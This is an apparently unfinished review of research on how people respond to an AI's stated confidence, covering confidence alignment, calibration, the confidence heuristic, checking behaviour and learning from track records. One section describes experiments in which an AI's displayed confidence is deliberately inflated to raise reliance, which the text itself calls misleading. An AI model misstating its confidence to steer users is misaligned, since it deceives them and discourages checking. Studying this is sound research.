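People's confidence moves towards the AI's, although comparing the two assumes that they are independent. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first round, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Even in the second round, people recorded their answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so any change in their confidence had to carry over from earlier cases.

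In each round, Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank once the AI was involved (d = 0.42) and was still smaller than at the start after the AI was removed (d = 0.30), though both effects are fairly small. Half of the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and this feedback weakened the shift. Without feedback, the effect was 0.53 while the AI was involved and 0.41 afterwards. With feedback, it was 0.32 while the AI was involved, and by the last round the gap no longer differed significantly from its starting size.

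The AI's role made no significant difference. Some participants received its advice and made the final decision, some worked under a rule that selected the answer given with more confidence, and some only watched the AI decide. The effect apparently occurred even in those who only watched.

The shift worsened most people's calibration. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own, and this did not change significantly between rounds. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it took them further from their real accuracy. The AI's confidence was about right for its own accuracy but too high for theirs. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer to it improved their calibration. In the first round, more accurate people were also slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this correlation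 disappeared in the later rounds.

Li and colleagues did not include a group with a less confident AI, so they can't rule out that people would have grown more confident with practice anyway. They point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. This is weak evidence, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate their confidence again.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) offers a better test. Its 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with the correct answers shown, then saw a neural network's prediction after each of 100 judgements, and finally worked alone. The network was right about 94% of the time, and each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw its original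 probabilities, which were underconfident. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with an average error about 4.6 percentage points lower than before. The share of their estimates that were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher fell from almost half at first to less than 40% in the final test. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The group with the overcautious probabilities seems to have picked up the network's general caution without learning which cells called for it.

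People's confidence therefore responds to the confidence an AI expresses, and a cautious AI can correct overconfidence. The well-calibrated probabilities did not make participants' confidence more extreme, perhaps because it was already so extreme at the start.

An AI's explanations can also raise people's confidence in their own answers without making those answers more accurate. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation of it. After the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

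### Why borrowed confidence spoils the comparison

A second opinion is useful because it can be right when the first is wrong. The average participant in Li and colleagues' experiment was right 64% of the time. If such a person and an AI that is right 80% of the time make unrelated errors, an answer they agree on has an 88% chance of being right. But if the person has picked up the AI's confidence and now says "80%" too, anyone who takes both figures at face value will put the chance at 94%. That is too high, because the person's extra confidence came from the AI and isn't further evidence.

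In practice, agreement was even weaker evidence that an answer was right. If their errors had been unrelated, the person and the AI would have agreed in about 58% of cases. Participants who had the AI as an advisor agreed with it from the start, and kept that answer, in 69% of cases. If they were right 64% of the time, the answers they shared with the AI had only about an 82% chance of being right, barely more than the AI's answers overall. The people and the AI must often have been wrong about the same cases.

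Borrowed confidence can also lead people to overrule the AI when they disagree with it. Suppose a person is 73% confident in her answer, the AI is 75% confident in a different one, and she follows the rule of siding with whoever is more confident. She should then accept the AI's answer. But if weeks of working with a confident AI have raised her confidence to 78%, she will overrule it, though she is no better at the task. Li and colleagues' results fit this account. Among people who had the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration rejected more of its right answers and accepted fewer of its wrong ones, and their final answers were less accurate. These are correlations, so they don't prove that borrowed confidence caused the errors.

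Poor calibration could do more damage when software compares the AI's confidence with the person's. When a rule chose the more confident answer, poor calibration was associated with more cases of using the AI's answer when only the person was right, and more cases of using the person's answer when only the AI was right. The closer the two confidence levels are, the less basis the rule has for choosing between the answers.

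### Overstating the AI's confidence

If people combine their own confidence with an AI system's badly, the system could adjust the confidence it reports to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, identifying American cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The advice presented as an AI's was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. The researchers used responses from 246 people to model when people change their answer after advice, and by how much. They then searched for the confidence scores that would lead to the best final answers.

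Their adjustment works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right:

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an original confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer stays the same. The best adjustment found raised the advice's stated confidence considerably, especially when the original confidence was close to 50%.

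Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the inflated scores on new participants, 50 for each task. In the United States, final accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, where they tested two tasks, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The increase was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries.

The inflated scores ranked the answers in the same order as the original scores, so they added no information about which answers were right. They most likely helped by getting people to follow the advice more often, which helps only when the advice is more accurate than the people receiving it. For paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the advice is right in 84% of disagreements, so persuading people to switch helps about five times as often as it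 hurts. If people were right 70% of the time and the advice 60%, the advice would be right in only 39% of disagreements, and the same persuasion would make people less accurate.

The experiment met this condition on all four tasks. Participants also received no feedback on individual answers, so they could not find out that the scores were too high. Vodrahalli and colleagues add that they did not test experts or study how people adapt over time.

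### Aligning the AI's confidence with the user's

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, start from a different problem, which is that a confidence score can be calibrated over all cases and still mislead someone who has information the AI lacks. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 400 patients for a disease. The AI gives each patient either a 40% or a 60% chance of having it, and the doctor either doubts or suspects that the patient has it. Each cell of the table describes 100 patients.

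| Patients who have the disease | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts it | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Doctor suspects it | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients with a score of 40% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 with a score of 60%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because 55% of the patients she suspects of having the disease do have it, compared with 45% of those she doubts have it. But among the patients she suspects of having the disease, those with a score of 60% are less likely to have it than those with a score of 40%.

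If treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, the best policy is to treat the two groups with 70 and 80 sick patients, which gives the right decision for 75% of patients. A doctor is unlikely to choose this policy, because she would have to treat the patients she suspects when the AI's score is low but not when it is high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who treats one patient will also treat any other whom both she and the AI consider more likely to have the disease. The best policy that fits this assumption treats everyone except the patients whom both consider unlikely to have the disease, and it is right for 70%. They prove that infinitely many such situations exist, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

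Their condition for avoiding this is called human alignment. It requires that when the person and the AI are both at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of the user's confidence. The doctor would record her suspicion first and then see 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on her suspicion and the AI's original score. She could then treat everyone above 50% and reach the full 75%.

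In public data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, alignment was best for recognising cities, the only task on which people with the AI's advice did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution about this comparison.

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and gave their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence, which was calibrated by design, and could revise their guess. In one group, the researchers deliberately disrupted the alignment between the players' confidence and the AI's. When a pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied,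 they made players more likely to see black cards, and when it held fewer, more likely to see red ones. For a given level of AI confidence, players therefore tended to feel less sure of red when red was more likely.

Players in the better-aligned groups were more likely, by at least 15 percentage points, to correct a first guess that was not the best one. But those players also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison used the same misleading cards and changed only the AI's scores, calibrating them separately for each level of the players' confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. There was strong evidence that players kept good first guesses more often, but only weak evidence that they corrected more of the poor ones.

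Alignment may further benefit people who use an AI repeatedly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a single cut-off for the AI's score at each level of the user's confidence. With four levels of confidence and 100 possible scores, the user has to learn four cut-offs, when she might otherwise have to learn 400 separate combinations. The proof assumes that users find out the truth after every decision, but the engineer finds out only when she delegates.

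### Whether a tuned score is still honest

An AI that displays 80% confidence when its answer has a 60% chance of being right gives the user false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say their method is not suitable for practical use.

An inflated confidence score is a problem even if it improves the immediate decision, because people may also use the score to decide whether to check the answer, and inflation makes checking look less worthwhile than it is. Users who see the results will also discover that answers marked "80%" are wrong too often, and may then discount accurate scores as well. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that exaggerated confidence could also make users more confident in themselves, and so less willing to follow the AI, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

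Calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's confidence is much easier to defend. When the doctor sees 70% for a patient she suspects, the figure is accurate for patients like that one. But two doctors may see different scores for the same patient. The score also already reflects the doctor's suspicion, so if she raises it further because she is suspicious, she counts the same evidence twice. And if her confidence drifts towards the AI's, a correction based on her earlier judgements will go out of date.

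The best distortion also depends on what the score is for. Overstated confidence improved people's decisions while they had the advice, whereas understated confidence improved their calibration after the advice was withdrawn. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* therefore recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any adjusted version. None of these experiments tested whether an exaggerated score still works on people who know it is exaggerated.

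## Whether confidence replaces checking

People may use an AI's confidence to decide whether to check an answer as well as whether to accept it. Few experiments have recorded whether people check. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of decisions made with AI advice. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with human advisors, in which some participants had to pay to find out whether their advisor was right.

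### Two accounts of why confidence persuades

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisors who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they thought he had made more correct predictions.

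In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), two advisors always predicted the same direction for a stock and were right on 18 of 24 occasions, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Sah and colleagues suggest that he looked better to anyone who judged one stock at a time. A stock with a 65% chance of rising rises 65% of the time, and each time it does, the advisor who said 80% seems closer to the truth. His overconfidence shows only over many stocks, when those he rated at 80% rise less than 80% of the time.

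Price and Stone explained their results by the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The heuristic can work well. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace it to a mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen. In the model, two people want the same outcome and each speaks as confidently as their information warrants, so both do best by following whoever is surer. Pulford and colleagues tested this with pairs of students who tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs, one working from a good likeness and the other from a poor one. Those with better evidence were more confident, and their confidence helped them persuade their partners. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the heuristic worked about as well by instant message as face to face, so it doesn't depend on voice or facial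 expression.

Relying on a speaker's confidence instead of checking fails when the speaker has a motive other than informing the listener, as a used-car dealer does, or when the speaker's confidence isn't tied to what they know. Many AI systems have the second problem, since their stated confidence only modestly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

A rival account holds that people presume calibration, meaning they assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they learn otherwise, and then revise their opinion of the speaker. The idea comes from a 2007 paper on witnesses by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong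 about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), people chose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Calibration explained whom they believed better than confidence or accuracy alone, neither of which was sufficient.

Both accounts predict that confident speakers will be more persuasive at first, but they differ on what happens after a confident mistake. Under the heuristic, confident speakers remain more persuasive. If people presume calibration, speakers lose more credibility for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, which means people treat confidence as a claim they can test.

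### Paying to check an advisor

Sah and colleagues tested the two accounts by having people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges. They then saw the range an advisor thought most likely and how confident the advisor was in it, and could revise their answer. The researchers told participants that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. Better answers raised participants' chance of winning $100.

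Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two were very confident, at 95% on average, and two were unsure, at 30%. In each pair, one advisor was right about five photographs in a row and the other was wrong about all five, so confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of these photographs. Confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisors from 3.67 to 4.00, but lowered that of inaccurate ones from 2.84 to 2.23. Participants then judged five more photographs, with advice but no confidence ratings. They moved their estimates 84% of the way towards the advice if their advisor had been accurate and 54% if not. The advisor's earlier confidence made no significant difference. These results fit the presumption of calibration and give little support to the heuristic.

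The second experiment, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied how easily people could learn about their advisor's accuracy. Some got free feedback after each photograph and some got none. Others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets from each photograph. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
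|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, people did not follow confident advisors significantly more than unsure ones, and they again gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong. When there was no feedback, or people had to pay for it, they followed confident advisors significantly more, regardless of accuracy.

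People were more cautious in rating confident advisors than in following them. Without feedback, participants gave confident advisors a credibility rating of 3.54, below the 4.41 they gave when free feedback showed that a confident advisor was right. Yet they followed the accurate, confident advisor about as closely in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). Without feedback, they seem to have had doubts about the confident advisor that they didn't act on.

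When people had to pay for feedback, those with a confident advisor bought it an average of 0.63 times, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unsure one. 35% of people with a confident advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The advisor's accuracy had no effect on how often people bought feedback. People who never bought it moved 83% of the way towards confident advice and 42% of the way towards unsure advice. Among those who did buy it, the advisor's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the feedback may not have caused this difference between buyers and non-buyers.

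The purchases are the clearest evidence in this research that confidence reassures people. Following a confident advisor can be a reasonable use of evidence, but only the feedback could show whether the advisor's confidence was a sign of accuracy, and confidence made people less interested in that feedback.

However, people who assume an advisor is well calibrated could behave the same way. Someone who takes 95% at face value expects the advisor to be right 19 times out of 20, so paying to find out seems wasteful. When an advisor says 30%, the result is harder to predict and more worth knowing. Before receiving any feedback, participants had no particular reason to think the 95% was exaggerated.

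On this reading, they used confidence as evidence but accepted it without testing it. People are supposed to drop the presumption once they see that an advisor is badly calibrated, but here it kept them from checking whether the advisor was well calibrated. When checking takes effort, someone who would change their mind if shown the facts may act like someone who merely feels reassured.

The scoring rule gives a rough idea of what one check was worth. Putting all of one's probability on the right range earned two tickets, and putting it all on a wrong range lost one. The estimate assumes that a participant working alone would spread it evenly over four ranges, one of them right, which earns about 0.3 tickets. It also assumes that without feedback this person would follow a confident advisor completely and ignore an unsure one. Half of the confident advisors were always wrong, so checking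 one on the first photograph would save an average of about 2.6 tickets over the other four. Half of the unsure advisors were always right, so checking one of them would gain an average of about 3.4. Both figures are well above the one ticket that participants gave up to check. Checking was worth only about 30% more with an unsure advisor, but people did it two and a half times as often. They couldn't have calculated these values, because nobody had told them that confidence and accuracy were unrelated.

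Sah and colleagues also consider why Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident advisor after seeing his results. Those students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to accuracy. The gap between 65% and 80% was also much smaller than the one between 30% and 95%, and perhaps too small for them to notice the overconfidence. If so, people may not notice mild overconfidence even when feedback is free.

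### When people prefer an uncertain advisor

Other research suggests that people don't always want certainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. People thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* gives examples, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win. When people had to choose between two advisors, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

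The difference seems to depend on whether the uncertainty is about the advisor's knowledge or the event itself. An advisor who says "I'm not sure" may not know much, but one who says "57%" sounds like someone who knows a lot about a game that nobody can predict. Kim and colleagues' results on medical answers fit this distinction, since people were less willing to use an AI when its answers included "I'm not sure", but not when they included "It's unclear".

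Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether people also follow uncertain advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), they ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted sports results. Participants made a forecast and then saw another one, which in ten of the studies came from a statistical model. Some saw only a single number, such as a total of 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the forecast more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

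A range can be useful evidence because it shows people whether their own guess is far off. But the result did not depend on whether the advice was good or whether people knew the advisor's record. Admitting uncertainty can therefore make even poor advice more persuasive.

Some people even count high confidence against an advisor. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflective people were with a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that the outcome was close to certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident advisor more. Both results may be right, because enjoying hard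 thinking is different from avoiding tempting mistakes.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even when their average confidence was lower. This is a sensible way to judge advisors, because confidence that never varies can't help people tell which predictions are more likely to be right.

These studies show limits to the confidence heuristic, but they measured whom people preferred or followed, not whether people checked what they were told. Someone may admire a cautious forecaster and therefore see no need to check the forecast.

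### How a display of uncertainty can reassure

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang directly recorded whether people checked an AI's answers. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all of them graduates, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or use a search panel on the same screen, and the researchers logged their use of both.

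Each of the four groups had 48 people. One group saw the answers alone. The second saw a bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the reasoning into separate claims for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the words of the answer shaded in red, with darker shading on words the model had given a lower probability.

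| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answers that were right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Marking single words raised agreement with the AI by nearly six points. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the marking seems to have reassured people. However, the effect was only just significant, and the researchers made many comparisons between fairly small groups.

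The shading may reassure readers about false claims because it is based on word probability. This measures how predictable each word was to the model at that point in the sentence, not whether the sentence is true. If nearly every word in a false claim was predictable, a reader would see almost no shading. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

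The diagram of reasoning steps had the clearest effect on checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They more often said they had based their answer on the AI's (74% against 68%), but they did not agree with the AI more often and were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. Reading arguments for and against an answer, each with a percentage, feels like examining it, but the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages, so the same error could affect all three.

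People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, while the group without a display showed no significant difference. The diagram group searched about as often on wrong answers as the other group did overall, and most of the drop in searching came on right answers, where checking was less useful. A diagram that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones would produce the same pattern, so the drop doesn't prove that the diagram misled them. They also accepted no more of the AI's wrong answers than the other group did, so searching less did no visible harm.

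The checks may not have helped much anyway. Even without a display, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, though many had looked for other information. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful checking for this reason. A display that discouraged checking could do far more harm on questions that a quick search would answer.

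A single confidence score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change their agreement with the AI or their checking. Some participants did treat the score as evidence. One said that at around 50% they "had to really dig" to check the response. Others noticed that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. This criticism was fair, because the researchers had not corrected the model's scores for overconfidence.

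### When having an answer is enough

People may also check less because they already have an answer, however confident it sounds. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans, some after seeing AI advice that left out relevant information. Those who saw the advice included about 7 percentage points less of the missing information than the others did, apparently because they had not checked the advice thoroughly. But how thoroughly they checked was unrelated to their confidence in the AI. If confidence replaced checking, the participants most confident in the AI should have missed the most information.

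*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect on admitting ignorance. In its first experiment, people without access to AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time. People who could ask for it declined far less often, although they were just as free to decline. Advice also nearly doubled people's confidence in their answers. According to the title, the effect held when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

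Expressed certainty can still add to this effect. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people judged factual claims with an AI's help and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. They were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, but people's confidence followed the AI's apparent certainty more closely than its accuracy.

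The effort that checking takes also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they could see source passages or an AI's explanation. With explanations, however, they accepted more of the answers that drew on several pieces of information. The paper suggests that they may have preferred an easy answer when checking was hard. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish sources, which make checking easier, from explanations, which may only make an answer feel complete. In one experiment they review, explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers.

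Hedges can lead people to check more, as in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people searched the web more after hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues' trivia game is weaker evidence because players who chose not to rely on the agent said they would look the answer up later, but the game never required them to. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) nevertheless cites the game as showing that "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer.

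### Checking in real conversations

In the laboratory, a search panel beside the answer may remind people to check it. Biswas and Lin instead studied how people reply to chatbots in ordinary use, drawing on 489,283 exchanges from nearly 100,000 conversations. In about three quarters of the exchanges, the chatbot made a checkable claim and the user responded to it. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases and carried on without visible objection in the rest.

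Whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty had little to do with whether users checked, disputed or accepted its answer. After controlling for topic, model and reply length, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. On technical questions, users checked uncertain answers slightly more but disputed them less, perhaps because a user with a broken program wants to understand the doubtful part of an answer before rejecting it.

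Appeals to authority did not seem to make people question answers less either. Almost 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other outside source, but only 1.3% included a web address. Users checked and disputed the answers that mentioned an outside source more often than other answers.

These associations may not be effects of the chatbot's wording, because a chatbot is more likely to hedge or mention research when the subject is difficult or contested, and users may question answers on such subjects however they are worded. The records also miss any checking done outside the chat, so a user who checked an answer elsewhere and was satisfied would look like one who accepted it at once. A language model sorted the replies, and one person reviewed a sample of those it had labelled as checking or disputing and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

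Much of the checking in the records is also weak. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another statement of confidence from the same system that gave the answer.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Scepticism was more common in technical help and information seeking than in writing tasks. The conversation's topic, purpose and stage predicted a user's next move better (AUC 0.59) than the features of the chatbot's answer did (AUC 0.55), though both were weak predictors. Whether people question a chatbot therefore seems to depend more on what they are trying to do than on how sure it sounds.

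## What people learn from a track record

To learn how much weight an AI's confidence deserves, a user has to see many outcomes and remember how sure the AI sounded each time. Then she can compare how often it was right when it sounded sure with how often it was right when it sounded unsure. AI A and AI B from the engineer's example are both right 75% of the time, so a user who only counted successes would never discover that only B's confidence is useful to her.

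### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose two AIs say "90%" after every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other only 70%. A user has one of them and doesn't know which. The better AI is about 1.3 times as likely to give a right answer (0.9/0.7), and the worse one is three times as likely to give a wrong answer (0.3/0.1). Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that she has the better AI by about 1.3, and each wrong answer divides them by three, so one error outweighs four successes.

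After ten answers, her best rule is to conclude that she has the better AI if at most one was wrong, but she will still be mistaken about one time in five. To bring that risk below 5%, whichever AI she has, she needs 41 outcomes, and she should conclude that she has the better AI if at most seven answers were wrong. Smaller differences take many more outcomes to detect. Telling an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time takes about 200.

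All 41 answers must have the same stated confidence. If the AI says "90%" after a quarter of its answers, she must follow about 160 answers to collect 41. Unsure answers can be rarer still. In 40 tasks, AI A sounds unsure about five times, far too few to show whether those answers are worse than the rest.

### Learning in ideal conditions

People can learn quickly from an AI's track record when they see each outcome immediately, alongside the confidence the AI stated. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most frequent, and the AI's confidence in that answer. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence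 related to its accuracy.

Each participant used one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time. The first was reasonably well calibrated, the second was overconfident, and the third was underconfident. The fourth was more likely to be right when it sounded less sure.

| AI's confidence | Correct verdicts, first ten cases | Correct verdicts, last ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
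| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People evidently can correct for inflated or understated numbers if the ranking is still useful. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that works on log-odds:

perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. After each case, both change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the probability they gave the AI of being right. If they gave an answer a 90% chance, the surprise is 0.1 when it is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, so confident errors change b and w the most. In the fitted model, people began by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. General trust then fell in the overconfident group and rose in the underconfident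 group.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people got 60% or fewer of the last 20 cases right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who did ended up giving the AI's confidence almost no weight. They had apparently stopped treating confidence as a sign of accuracy without learning to read it the other way round. None of the four AIs had uninformative confidence, so this is only indirect evidence that people would abandon the confidence heuristic when outcomes plainly contradict it.

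The AI's confidence was also an unusually clear signal. A perfect judge could have reached 97% accuracy from it alone, whereas chatbots' stated confidence often only modestly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Chatbot users would need more cases to learn as much.

### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

A quicker method might be to tell users that an AI is overconfident or underconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. People were right about 65% of the time alone. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the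 third.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers. Then they said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident one judged it correctly, less than the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought that the AI's confidence was about right.

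In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, gave feedback on each practice photograph and reported the AI's accuracy at the end. This time 76.2% recognised the underconfident AI and 73.8% the overconfident one. The explicit statement probably accounts for most of this recognition, because ten outcomes are weak evidence of an AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 70% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to get exactly seven out of ten right as one that is right 80% of the time.

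Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Did not switch to a right answer | Gain in accuracy (points) | Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident AI, no help | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 | 4.99 |
| Underconfident AI, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 | 4.42 |
| Calibrated AI, no help | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 | 5.17 |
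| Calibrated AI, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 | 5.01 |
| Overconfident AI, no help | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 | 5.22 |
| Overconfident AI, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 | 4.42 |

The figures for not switching to a right answer look high, apparently because they include photographs on which people had agreed with the AI from the start, but the differences between groups are still informative.

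Without help, people took the AI's stated confidence roughly at face value. They followed the overconfident AI into more errors and rejected more of the underconfident AI's right answers, and in both cases they gained less accuracy than people with the calibrated AI. Telling people about the overconfidence reduced switches to wrong answers from 41% to 32%, but it also made them pass up more right answers (80%, up from 73%), so the gain in accuracy did not change significantly.

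The wording of the warning may explain some of this. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was only 10. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have expected it to be right 60% of the time, which is below people's own accuracy.

That explanation doesn't fit the underconfident AI. Participants learned that it was more accurate than it claimed, which is a reason to trust its predictions more, but their trust in its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42 and they did not follow it significantly more often. People seem to have treated poor calibration as a general fault in the AI rather than as an error they could correct. This comparison is between two separate experiments, with 42 people in each group, and it can't distinguish the effect of the statement from that of the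 feedback.

The participants in the dot experiment did learn to adjust for underconfidence. They saw 50 outcomes next to the stated confidence, which showed them how large a correction to make, whereas a label such as "underconfident" gives only the direction of the correction.

### After a run of confident errors

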